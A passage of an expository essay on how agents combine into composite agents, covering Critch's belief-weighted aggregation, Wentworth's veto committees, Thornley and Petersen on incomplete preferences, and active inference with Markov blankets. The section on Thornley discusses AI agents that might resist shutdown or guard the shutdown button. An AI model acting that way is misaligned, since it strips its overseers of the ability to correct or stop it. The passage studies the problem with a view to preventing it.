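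Critch proves that such a policy uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that party, and that each party's influence equals its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's influence is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If each makes the same forecast for the next day, more rain raises the ratio to 81 to 1, while a dry day makes their influences equal again.

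The proof is short.

1. The machine can choose randomly between policies, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, as it does for agents who share beliefs. The only difference is that Alice's expectation uses Alice's probabilities and Bob's uses Bob's.
2. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she expects if it rains plus 0.1 times what she expects if it doesn't. For Bob, the two numbers are the other way round.
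3. The part of the sum that concerns rain is therefore Alice's weight × 0.9 × her expected utility given rain, plus Bob's weight × 0.1 × his.
4. The machine sees the weather before it acts, so it can maximise this part without affecting what it does on a dry day.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them tomorrow, and they disagree about the weather. (In Critch's version they disagree about the colour of the cake, but the example works the same way.) Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. The table gives the weighted sums, leaving out the equal starting weights.

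| Robot's choice | After rain | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Alice gets the whole cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it doesn't, so the robot is in effect settling a bet between them. Beforehand, each is 90% sure of winning and expects 27, while an even split would give each only 20. Each also expects to end up with 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the influence. They can both expect this much only because they disagree about the chance of rain. A smaller disagreement might not affect how the robot divides the cake. If Alice put the chance of rain at 60% and Bob at 40%, the robot would split the cake evenly whether or not it rained.

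Fixed weights can't achieve this. If Alice's weight is below a third, Bob always gets the whole cake. If her weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and if it is higher, Alice always gets all of it. When her weight is exactly a third or two thirds, the robot could use the weather to break the tie, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

So the composite isn't an expected-utility maximiser with one fixed utility function over divisions of the cake, because the weather changes which division it prefers, even though neither Alice nor Bob cares about the weather. Critch shows that it behaves like a single agent that imagines a hidden coin toss. If the coin landed heads, Alice's beliefs are true and her utility function is the correct one, and if it landed tails, Bob's are. The agent then treats rain as evidence that it should serve Alice,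 although rain isn't actually evidence about who deserves cake. Critch suggests that a person who worked this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely expects Alice and Bob to get 15 each on average, which is worse than splitting the cake. With equal starting weights, Critch's rule would also let the duel go ahead, since both gentlemen expect 0.1 from it and 0 from staying at home. Mongin and Critch can both be right because they are asking different questions. Mongin asks when an agreement should persuade an outside observer, while Critch asks what two parties, perhaps rival countries, would agree to build together instead of racing to build separate AI systems. Those parties will judge any proposal by their own beliefs.

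Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. An example from Mongin shows why this matters. Two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back. Say 1% of the balls in the urn are white. Each person sees only their own ball, which is white, so each gives a 1% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Averaging their answers gives 1%. But anyone who knows how they reasoned can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. People in this position should share what they know before they bet.

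### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a small simulated grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes every move works. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes a move fails 20% of the time, sending the robot to a neighbouring square. They turned this into a single planning problem with a hidden coin and computed an approximate solution using 331 possible divisions of influence.

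When every move worked, the robot headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The party that expected slips had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so its influence relative to the other party's had fallen by a factor of about six. In the slippery version, the first move failed. The party that expected no slips had given this a probability of zero, so it immediately and permanently lost all its influence, as any party does when something it considers impossible happens.

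The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that people would accept such a robot. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted this, since people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. Two reviewers also asked how the parties would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another pointed out that the robot plans from models it already has, so it isn't really doing reinforcement learning.

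The rule can still give sub-agents a reason to lie about their beliefs, although the same reviewer thought it removed that temptation by rewarding accurate predictions. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, Bob still says 10%, and their starting weights stay equal. If she is honest, she gets the whole cake after rain and none after a dry day, so she expects 18. If she says 50%, she still gets the whole cake after rain, but the robot now splits it on a dry day, so she expects 26. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

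### When the loser wants to leave

Once it has rained, Bob has no cake and good reason to regret agreeing. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) expect the same problem with contracts and treaties. A Pareto-optimal contract between parties with different beliefs tends to contain hidden bets. Critch and Russell suggest that making these bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still honour the contract after one of them loses a bet.

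Desai and colleagues examined when a losing party would be tempted to leave. At each step, they estimated how much reward the party still expected by running 100 simulations of the world it believed in. The party that wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the robot turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The party that had ruled out slips knew after one move that it had lost. So a party that is losing gradually may cooperate for a long time and then suddenly want to leave. The experiment doesn't show whether it would leave, because neither party could do anything about the robot.

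The usual reply is that the parties should commit in advance. If either could insist on half the cake after seeing the weather, whoever lost the bet always would, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. So before seeing the weather, each would give up as much as 7 units to make the deal binding. This is a good answer if they can build a machine that neither can later alter. It is weaker for the departments of a firm or the desires of a person, which still influence what the firm or person does after the bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties to an agreement usually stay around, and leave modeling the control they keep to future work.

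A composite that can't bind its members can still settle smaller bets. Suppose a quarter of the cake is worth 10, three quarters are worth 25, and a member who walks out gets 10. The robot could give the winner three quarters and the loser a quarter, so that the loser gains nothing by leaving. Beforehand, each member expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than 27 but better than an even split.

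## Sub-agents with a veto: incomplete preferences

If the members of a composite can't bind one another in advance, each may insist on a veto. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) considers a committee that changes its pizza only when every member consents. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will accept either topping on a plain cheese pizza, and it will then accept the other as an addition. But it won't swap one topping for the other, because the member who wanted the first topping would object, so it keeps whichever topping it gets first until someone offers both.

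The committee is not indifferent between the two toppings. An indifferent agent would swap them in either direction, and adding any small bonus to one would make the agent prefer it. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) uses the effect of a small bonus as a test for indifference. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Similarly, the committee won't give up pepperoni for mushrooms and a dollar if the first member values pepperoni at more than a dollar.

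The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. A utility function would have to assign pepperoni the same number as mushrooms, and also the same number as mushrooms with a dollar, but the committee prefers mushrooms with a dollar to mushrooms alone.

Still, nobcan turn this committee into a money pump. That would mean getting it to pay fees for a series of trades that ends with the original pizza, which would leave a member worse off. No series of trades can do this, because each member vetoes any trade that makes them worse off.

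According to Wentworth, markets behave in much the same way. Suppose tea and coffee each cost a dollar per unit. Alice spends three quarters of her money on tea and the rest on coffee, and Bob does the opposite. If Alice has $80 and Bob has $20, together they buy 65 units of tea and 35 of coffee. If Alice has $20 and Bob has $80, they buy 35 of tea and 65 of coffee at the same prices. So what the pair wants depends on how wealth is divided between them, and neither will just give money to the other. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single utility maximiser would make the same choices.

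### How many members a committee needs

Wentworth also argues the converse, that if an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some unanimous committee has the same preferences. One such committee has a member for every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, so do all the members, and the committee will move from A to B. If the agent has no preference between A and C, some members rank A higher and others rank C higher, so the committee won't move in either direction.

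A much smaller committee is usually enough. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when all of them do. A complete ranking has order dimension 1, and the preferences of Wentworth's pizza committee have order dimension 2. If there are three toppings, and an agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when it has all the other's toppings and more, the agent needs three members. More gaps in the preferences don't always require more members. If an agent has no preferences among ten options, two members with opposite rankings are enough. With infinitely many options, the order dimension may be infinite.

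Preferences can also depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this by treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different states. This makes the result more general but less informative, because almost any behaviour is free of cycles if every history counts as a separate state.

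Veto committees can contain other veto committees. If every department of a firm needs the consent of all its employees, and the firm needs the consent of all its departments, then the firm is a veto committee of all the employees. The parts and the whole have the same type of preferences, which may be incomplete, so this model meets Kulveit's first demand. Expected-utility maximisers combined under the same rule don't meet it, because the committee they form isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

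Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem, but conjectured that the members would then be expected-utility maximisers. An older theorem, from Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), covers part of this. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and shows that the remaining preferences can be represented by a set of expected utilities instead of just one. The agent prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility on every measure in the set. Nau needs a further axiom to ensure that each measure combines ordinary beliefs with an ordinary utility function. The theorem describes preferences at a single time, so it doesn't settle what happens to a committee as trades arrive one after another.

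### John and David order a pizza

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind. Nate Soares had persuaded him that a committee with vetoes can miss sure gains even though it never accepts a sure loss. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who share a pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
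| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and will get two offers, first to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade, and if he didn't, David would veto the second. They are left with mushroom, though both would be happier with pepperoni.

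They can avoid this by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto over the first trade, and David gives up his over the second. They then get pepperoni, and each gains 1. The contract also completes the committee's preferences, which now rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. It has to be binding, because once they have the anchovy pizza, David would like his veto back. If John expects him to take it back, John won't agree to the first trade.

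A simple contract can fail if one trade is more likely than the other. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 75% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
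| John gives up his, David has a 1/3 chance of losing his | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.75 |

David wouldn't sign the second contract, because he would lose more anchovy than he gained. The third contract avoids this problem by using a random number. Under it, anchovy is as likely as it was without a contract, and a 25% chance of pepperoni replaces the 25% chance of mushroom, so both of them gain.

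Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works in general. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. A contract can make the committee choose C over A with one probability and B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves C as common as before. The contract then replaces some of A with B, which every member welcomes.

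If no such C exists, the options fall into completely ranked groups, with no preferences between options in the same group. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has a reason to keep signing contracts until it is a utility maximiser. The complete ranking it reaches depends on bargaining, as do the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

This last step gives each outcome a number, but it doesn't show that the committee ranks lotteries by their average number, which would also require the independence axiom.

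If a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could earn money by arranging contracts to secure them. The argument challenges economists to explain why nobody does. Perhaps such contracts cost more than they bring in, or traders hide how much they want each good.

Wentworth and Lorell admit other gaps. Their John and David look only one trade ahead when they use their vetoes but plan far ahead when they sign contracts. This is odd for two people, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets an agent's preferences in advance. Also, if John and David disagree about how likely each offer is, there may be no contract of this kind that suits them both. They might then do better with a bet, as Alice and Bob did with the weather.

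One commenter doubted that a random contract secures sure gains. Suppose the only offers are to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and they arrive at random, with the second kind three times as common as the first. By the commenter's calculation, John should always give up his veto and David should give up his with probability 1/3. If the committee then starts with mushroom and receives one offer of each kind, in that order, it ends up with pepperoni only a third of the time.

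Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, only an improvement on strongly incomplete preferences. The members may find a better one. This is a fair defence of the claim that such preferences are unstable. The example also overstates the committee's loss. In the other two thirds of cases it has anchovy, which David likes better than pepperoni. John does badly, because he likes anchovy less than the pizza he started with.

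### Thornley blames the veto rule

AI safety researchers care about this dispute because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Thornley (2025) cites two theorems showing that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. An agent with such a preference may try to press the shutdown button or stop people from pressing it. Thornley would give up completeness so that the agent has no preference between shutting down earlier and later. If agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard might not last.

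In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the agent misses out on pepperoni because of the veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. John and David consider one trade at a time. An agent could instead use both utility functions to compare whole sequences of trades. It would discard any sequence if another was at least as good on both functions and better on one, then choose arbitrarily among the rest. If it starts with mushroom and expects the two offers, it can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. It rules out mushroom because pepperoni is better on both functions, but it may choose either of the others. So it avoids the loss without a contract and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

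This rule suits a single agent better than two people with real vetoes. If a fair coin decides between anchovy and pepperoni, John expects 2, the same as he gets from mushroom. If anchovy is more likely than pepperoni, he would rather veto the plan and keep the mushroom pizza.

Thornley had earlier described a policy for the opposite danger, in which an agent swaps pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. Under this policy, the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can foresee its own choices and the trades on offer. Suppose it turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. It wouldn't have done so if both were worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. Choosing C would go against the agent's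 preferences only if C were worse than B, but then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have turned down A.

Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. John and David may have to decide about anchovy without knowing whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a lottery. Suppose it plans to take pepperoni if it can, and there is a 50% chance of an offer. Accepting anchovy is worth 2 on John's utility function and 2.5 on David's, compared with 2 and 1 for mushroom, so the agent accepts. If the chance is 40%, accepting is worth 1.8 and 2.6. Neither choice is better on both functions, so either is reasonable.

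An agent that doesn't foresee the offer may miss out on the pepperoni. But it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer with more foresight might complete the agent's preferences for it, but adds that a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown could leave them incomplete. So the argument no longer shows that advanced agents will complete their preferences on their own.

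The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects Thornley's policy as irrational. His *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness and the other axioms of expected utility. In a reply to Thornley, he argues that an agent that has already given up pepperoni has no reason to refuse mushroom later, because mushroom is not worse than anything it can still get. He also points out that avoiding money pumps isn't enough to justify the policy, since an agent can avoid them by completing its preferences instead.

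These objections are serious as claims about what rationality requires, but weaker as predictions about AI systems, because an agent can easily record what it has turned down and loses nothing by consulting that record. The couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston had to stick to a plan they would have rejected if deciding afresh. Thornley's agent, by contrast, uses its memory only to choose between options when it has no preference.

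### Petersen's forward-looking rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves theorems about a rule much like Thornley's. Whenever the agent has a choice, it follows three steps.

1. It considers all the plans it can still carry out and discards any that are worse than another.
2. It also discards any that were worse than an acceptable plan it had earlier.
3. It picks any of the remaining plans.

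Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen. With a suitable planning method, this holds even when the agent is uncertain what will happen. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they have no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell are wrong to assume that the committee looks only one trade ahead and trades its current pizza only for one it prefers.

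The rule might still complete an agent's preferences gradually, as each choice limits the next. Wentworth suspected that it does so as soon as the agent picks a plan, because the agent then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen's post had already discussed a similar worry with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it picked that direction arbitrarily. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent offered the same options again might choose differently, so we can't conclude that it prefers what it chose the first time.

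Petersen is right that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, but Wentworth is worried about what the agent does after it chooses. The agent might choose a plan that includes guarding the shutdown button, and it would then carry out that plan as firmly as any other. Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal for that.

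Unexpected options can also restrict the agent's choices. If it turns down pepperoni for anchovy and is then unexpectedly offered mushroom, it has to keep the anchovy, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it turned down. It therefore behaves as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. Suppose an agent can compare two pots of coins only if they are the same colour. It always prefers the fuller of two red pots, but no series of surprises will force it to choose the fullest red pot over the fullest blue one, or the reverse. At least one pot of each colour always remains open to it.

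### Whether there is really a committee

Wentworth's representation describes only behaviour. A shopper who changes brands only when the new one is both cheaper and better acts exactly like a veto committee of two, but that is no reason to think there are two agents inside her. Committees of different sizes can also behave identically. If a third person joined John and David and ranked the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, the committee would accept the same trades as before.

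Wentworth goes further with people, betting that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other, not a single one. The representation gives little support to this claim about mechanism, because many mechanisms produce the same choices. One commenter on the post thought that a brain might settle many questions by majority, with groups of sub-agents fighting for control. Another suggested that a decision may look unanimous because only a few sub-agents are strong enough to block it.

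Whether the members are real also affects the argument about contracts. John and David have a reason to sign their contract because each gains from it. A single agent with the same incomplete preferences has nobody to sign with. Wentworth expects it to commit itself in the same way, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asks for a case where the agent itself, rather than a set of imagined members, would prefer to commit. The theorems rule out such a case for agents that follow Petersen's rule. The contract argument is therefore more convincing for firms and markets, whose members exist and can bargain. For a single agent, it requires either sub-agents that can make deals or a designer who makes the commitment for them.

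## Active inference: goals as predictions, and agents nested in agents

Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. It models a fox that wants to be fed as one that predicts it will be fed and acts to make the prediction come true.

The agent has a generative model, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. Suppose the fox thinks there is a 50% chance of a mouse under the snow. It has an 80% chance of hearing rustling if there is a mouse and a 20% chance if there isn't. If it hears rustling, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability of a mouse to 80%.

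Applying Bayes' rule exactly is often impossible. In de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the example is a model with 80 parameters that each take ten values, which would require a sum with 10⁸⁰ terms. An active inference agent instead adjusts its beliefs to lower its variational free energy. If q(s) is its belief about the state s and p(o, s) is the probability that its model gives to s together with the observation o, this quantity is

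F = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(o, s))

F also equals the KL divergence of q from the correct Bayesian answer plus the surprisal, −ln p(o), which is high when the agent observes something unlikely under its model. If the fox ignores the rustling and still believes 50%, F is 0.92. If it believes 80%, the divergence is zero, so F equals the surprisal, 0.69, and no other belief can make it lower.

Besides revising its beliefs to fit what it observes, the fox can act to make its observations fit its beliefs. But a hungry fox could also make its predictions accurate by predicting hunger, so the usual solution is to give the agent a preference distribution that it can't revise. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent can then satisfy the predictions in this distribution only by acting. For example, the fox might assign a probability of 0.8 to being fed and 0.2 to being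 hungry, however often it has gone hungry.

### Two ways to write expected free energy

To plan, the agent has to evaluate actions before it knows what it will observe. It picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. In the formulas below, Q is what the agent predicts if it takes action a, and C is its preference distribution. The first standard form is

G(a) = KL divergence of Q(s|a) from C(s) + Σ Q(s|a) H(o|s)

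The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, depends on H(o|s), the entropy of the observations in state s, which is high when that state could produce many different observations. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that avoids ambiguity to someone who lost their keys at night and looks under the streetlight first, because there they can see whether the keys are present.

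The second standard form is

G(a) = −Σ Q(o|a) ln C(o) − Σ Q(o|a) × (KL divergence of Q(s|o, a) from Q(s|a))

The first sum, Σ Q(o|a) ln C(o), is the pragmatic value. It is the average log-probability that the preference distribution gives to what the agent will observe. The second is the information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, a cue that always shows the right place has an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, while a cue that is right 80% of the time has a gain of 0.19.

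Most presentations treat the two forms as interchangeable. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, proves that they are equal if risk compares predicted with preferred observations instead of states. Suppose an action leaves the fox fed 90% of the time, but its sense of being fed is right only 80% of the time. It will then feel fed with probability 0.74, while its preferred probability is 0.8. The first form adds the risk, 0.01, to the ambiguity, 0.50, and gives 0.51. The pragmatic value is −0.58 and the information gain is 0.07. The second form subtracts both from zero, which also gives 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51.

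If risk compares states, G can be much higher. A fox with this sense of fullness will feel fed 80% of the time only if it is always fed. The matching preference over states therefore gives hunger zero probability, and an action with a 10% chance of hunger has infinite risk. If the sense is right 60% of the time, the case Champion and colleagues work through, no preference over states matches, because the fox would need to assign a probability of 2 to being fed and −1 to being hungry.

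A designer can still build an active inference agent by defining preferences over either states or observations and using the corresponding formula, but the choice can matter. According to Champion and colleagues, the formula with preferences over states follows from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it doesn't yield the form with information gain. The formula with preferences over observations yields all the common forms, but its only justification so far is that it looks sensible.

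### Is expected utility a special case?

Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". They reason that the pragmatic value is expected utility if we take ln C(o) as the utility of o. But the agent minimises the whole of G, so the rest of the formula can change its choice.

Suppose the fox always knows whether it is fed, so ambiguity is zero and G is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. One action leaves the fox fed 90% of the time, and another leaves it fed 80% of the time.

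| Action | Expected log-preference | Entropy of outcomes | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed 90% of the time | −0.36 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Fed 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An expected-utility maximiser with utilities ln 0.8 and ln 0.2 chooses the first action. The active inference agent chooses the second, because its outcome probabilities match the preference distribution exactly. This agent treats a preference of 0.8 as a target frequency, so being fed more often counts as an error.

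No other utility function over being fed and being hungry would reproduce the agent's preferences. The agent prefers an 80:20 gamble between food and hunger to both certain food, which has an expected free energy of 0.22, and certain hunger, which has 1.61. An expected-utility maximiser would never prefer a gamble to both of its outcomes. Diamond's kidney example also had a gamble preferred to either certain outcome, but the reason was fairness between two people rather than the formula for expected free energy.

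The two theories agree when every available action has the same outcome entropy, for example when each action's outcome is certain, or when preferences are strong enough. With the two actions in the table, the fox chooses the 90% action once its preference for being fed exceeds about 0.85. If C(s) is proportional to exp(βu(s)) for some utility function u, minimising the divergence means maximising the sum of β times expected utility and the outcome entropy. The entropy matters less as β grows, so expected utility is a limiting case of active inference when outcomes are fully observed, though the two theories can disagree when preferences are moderate.

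Defenders of active inference also claim that it has an advantage in seeking information. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines their standard example, a maze with a reward worth 1 in one arm and a punishment worth −1 in the other. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the reward, and the agent has two moves. Earlier authors had claimed that an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to read the cue. Kuhn points out that a maximiser that compares whole plans will read the cue first, because doing so guarantees 1, while guessing is worth 0 on average.

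In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm. Over two rounds, it earns a total of 2 if it guesses correctly, 0 if it guesses wrong and 1 if it reads the cue first. An agent with linear utility is indifferent between guessing and reading the cue, but one that is even slightly risk-averse reads the cue. So expected-utility maximisers seek information when it improves later choices. Active inference adds a reason to seek information that will never be useful, which may help an agent in an unfamiliar world but waste its time in a familiar one.

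Kuhn's other example is a paraglider who can attempt a mountain 1 km high with a 60% chance of success or one 1.5 km high with a 40% chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm. Both options have an average height of 0.6 km and an outcome entropy of 0.67, so an active inference agent whose preference distribution is proportional to exp(height) is indifferent between them. A paraglider whose utility is the square root of height prefers the safer mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60 compared with 0.49. This counts against building preferences from raw rewards, but a designer could put the square root into the preference distribution instead. Kuhn sees a philosophical difficulty with that, since active inference is supposed to start from physics rather than subjective utilities.

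Expected free energy also resembles decision free energy, the quantity from bounded choice that subtracts a penalty for deliberation from utility, because optimising either one can mean minimising a KL divergence. Kuhn shows that both lead to the same action when outcomes are fully observed and the preference distribution doesn't depend on the action. When states are hidden, only expected free energy penalises ambiguity. More importantly, the divergence in expected free energy measures distance from a goal, while the one in decision free energy penalises departure from a default. Expected free energy also includes no penalty for the computation needed to calculate it.

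### Markov blankets

Active inference also proposes a way to find an agent's boundary, which Cartesian frames take as given. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, make a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold, a sensor shows it correctly 90% of the time, and a controller reads the sensor correctly 90% of the time. The controller's record then matches the weather on 82% of days. But if we know that the sensor shows "hot", the chance that the controller records "hot" is 90% whatever the weather is, so the weather tells us nothing more about the record. A full blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

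Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argued that in any random dynamical system with a blanket that keeps returning to the same range of states, the inside will appear to minimise free energy, as if it were inferring what is outside and acting to preserve itself. Friston illustrated this with simulations of a primordial soup. In de Vries's version, the mathematics shows that the internal and active states tend to drift towards states that are more probable in the long run. Describing this drift as inference requires interpreting the internal states as beliefs about the outside, and de Vries acknowledges that the equations don't force this interpretation.

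If a cell has a blanket, so might an organ made of cells and a person made of organs. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system that has its own. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) models this process computationally and concludes that hierarchical self-organisation entails blankets at several scales.

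De Vries gives three conditions under which a set of active inference agents forms a larger agent. A team of robot footballers can illustrate these conditions.

1. The agents influence each other only through their blankets. One player shouts or moves and another hears or sees it, but no player can directly change another's internal states.
2. Each agent's own inference is much faster than the interaction between agents. A slower description of the team can then average out the fast changes, such as the corrections a player makes to stay upright. *Answering Schrödinger's question* describes purposeful fluctuations at one scale as becoming fast random noise at the next.
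3. The team has a steady state of its own. It keeps returning to a limited range of formations.

The team's blanket then consists of the sensors and movements that connect its players to the ball and the other team. Whatever connects the players only to each other becomes internal to the team. When a player shouts to a teammate, for example, the shout is one of the player's actions but part of the team's internal processing.

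De Vries also uses nesting to explain curiosity. Random fluctuations in the parts tend to average out, so a large composite responds to its surroundings almost deterministically. Its remaining uncertainty is about the world, which gives it a reason to seek information. This argument holds only if the fluctuations are fairly independent. In a panicking crowd, they reinforce each other, and the crowd may be less predictable than its members.

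Nested blankets meet Kulveit's requirement that the parts and the whole be the same type of object. But the conditions are restrictive. Two negotiators who respond to each other as fast as they think violate the second condition, and a coalition that forms for one vote has no steady state. The conditions also don't provide a rule for combining the members' preference distributions into one. The team is counted as preferring whatever states it tends to occupy, even if no player wants them.

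### Finding the group's model

A group's generative model is hard to identify, even when the modeller has written the models of all its members. Waade and colleagues simulated a group of active inference agents inside a fixed blanket and gave it a gambling task with three levers, each with some probability of winning. They then used the group's observations and choices to estimate the generative model that best explained its behaviour, as a psychologist would with a person. The relationship between this model and the members' models was non-trivial even in this simple setting. So a group may still need to be studied as an agent in its own right, even when its members' goals are known.

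A group can also appear to make inferences when none of its members does. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates schools of fish that prefer the dark. Each fish swims more slowly in darker water and follows simple rules for staying with its neighbours. No fish estimates where the water gets darker, but the school still finds the shade because the fish's speeds together indicate the direction. If one of two fish is slower, the water is probably darker on its side, and the speed of a third fish, off the line between them, helps to narrow down the direction.

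Heins wrote a generative model for the whole school and used the fish's speeds to calculate what the school should believe about the direction of darkness. Accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, so 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.97 at the centre of schools of 64 fish but 0.54 for schools of 256, which cover so much water that the direction varies within them. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The calculated beliefs were also too confident in large schools. At 128 fish, the squared errors were about three times as large as the model's uncertainty implied.

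These results show that the school's speeds contain the information, but not that the school uses it. Heins hypothesizes that it does, and supports this by using the estimates to help predict where the school swims next. Even if the hypothesis is right, the school is closer to Minsky's society of simple processes than to an agent made of agents, because its members have no beliefs about darkness.

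### Objections to blankets as boundaries

Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), object that the term "Markov blanket" covers two different ideas. In statistics, a variable's blanket is a set of other variables in a model. Once we know their values, the rest of the model adds no information about that variable. Friston and others use the term for a physical boundary such as a cell membrane, which requires further assumptions that the statistics don't supply. When people pass a message down a line, anyone in the middle is a blanket between the people before and after, but that doesn't make either group an agent. A blanket can also disappear when the modeller adds a detail. If a draught from the window also affects the controller in the building directly, the sensor alone no longer separates the controller from the weather.

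In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Biehl and colleagues showed that different papers had defined blankets in ways that aren't equivalent, and they gave counterexamples to a central step in Friston's original argument. Friston and colleagues replied by discussing which kinds of coupling the argument allows between the inside, the blanket and the outside.

Later work concedes part of both objections. Waade and colleagues note that a blanket separates inside from outside statistically but not necessarily causally, and that newer formulations in terms of paths don't need the steady state. De Vries lists the assumptions and treats the choice of what internal states represent as a design decision. This approach works well for robots, whose designers know which parts are sensors and motors, but less well for a firm with contractors, part-time staff and directors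 who sit on other boards, because the modeller has to decide what is inside the firm before looking for a blanket.

A related problem is that if a system's preferred states are the ones it keeps returning to, a stone at the bottom of a valley prefers to be there. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. Defenders can answer that the principle describes how things that persist behave and was never meant to identify agents. We would then still need another way to identify agents, such as Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts.

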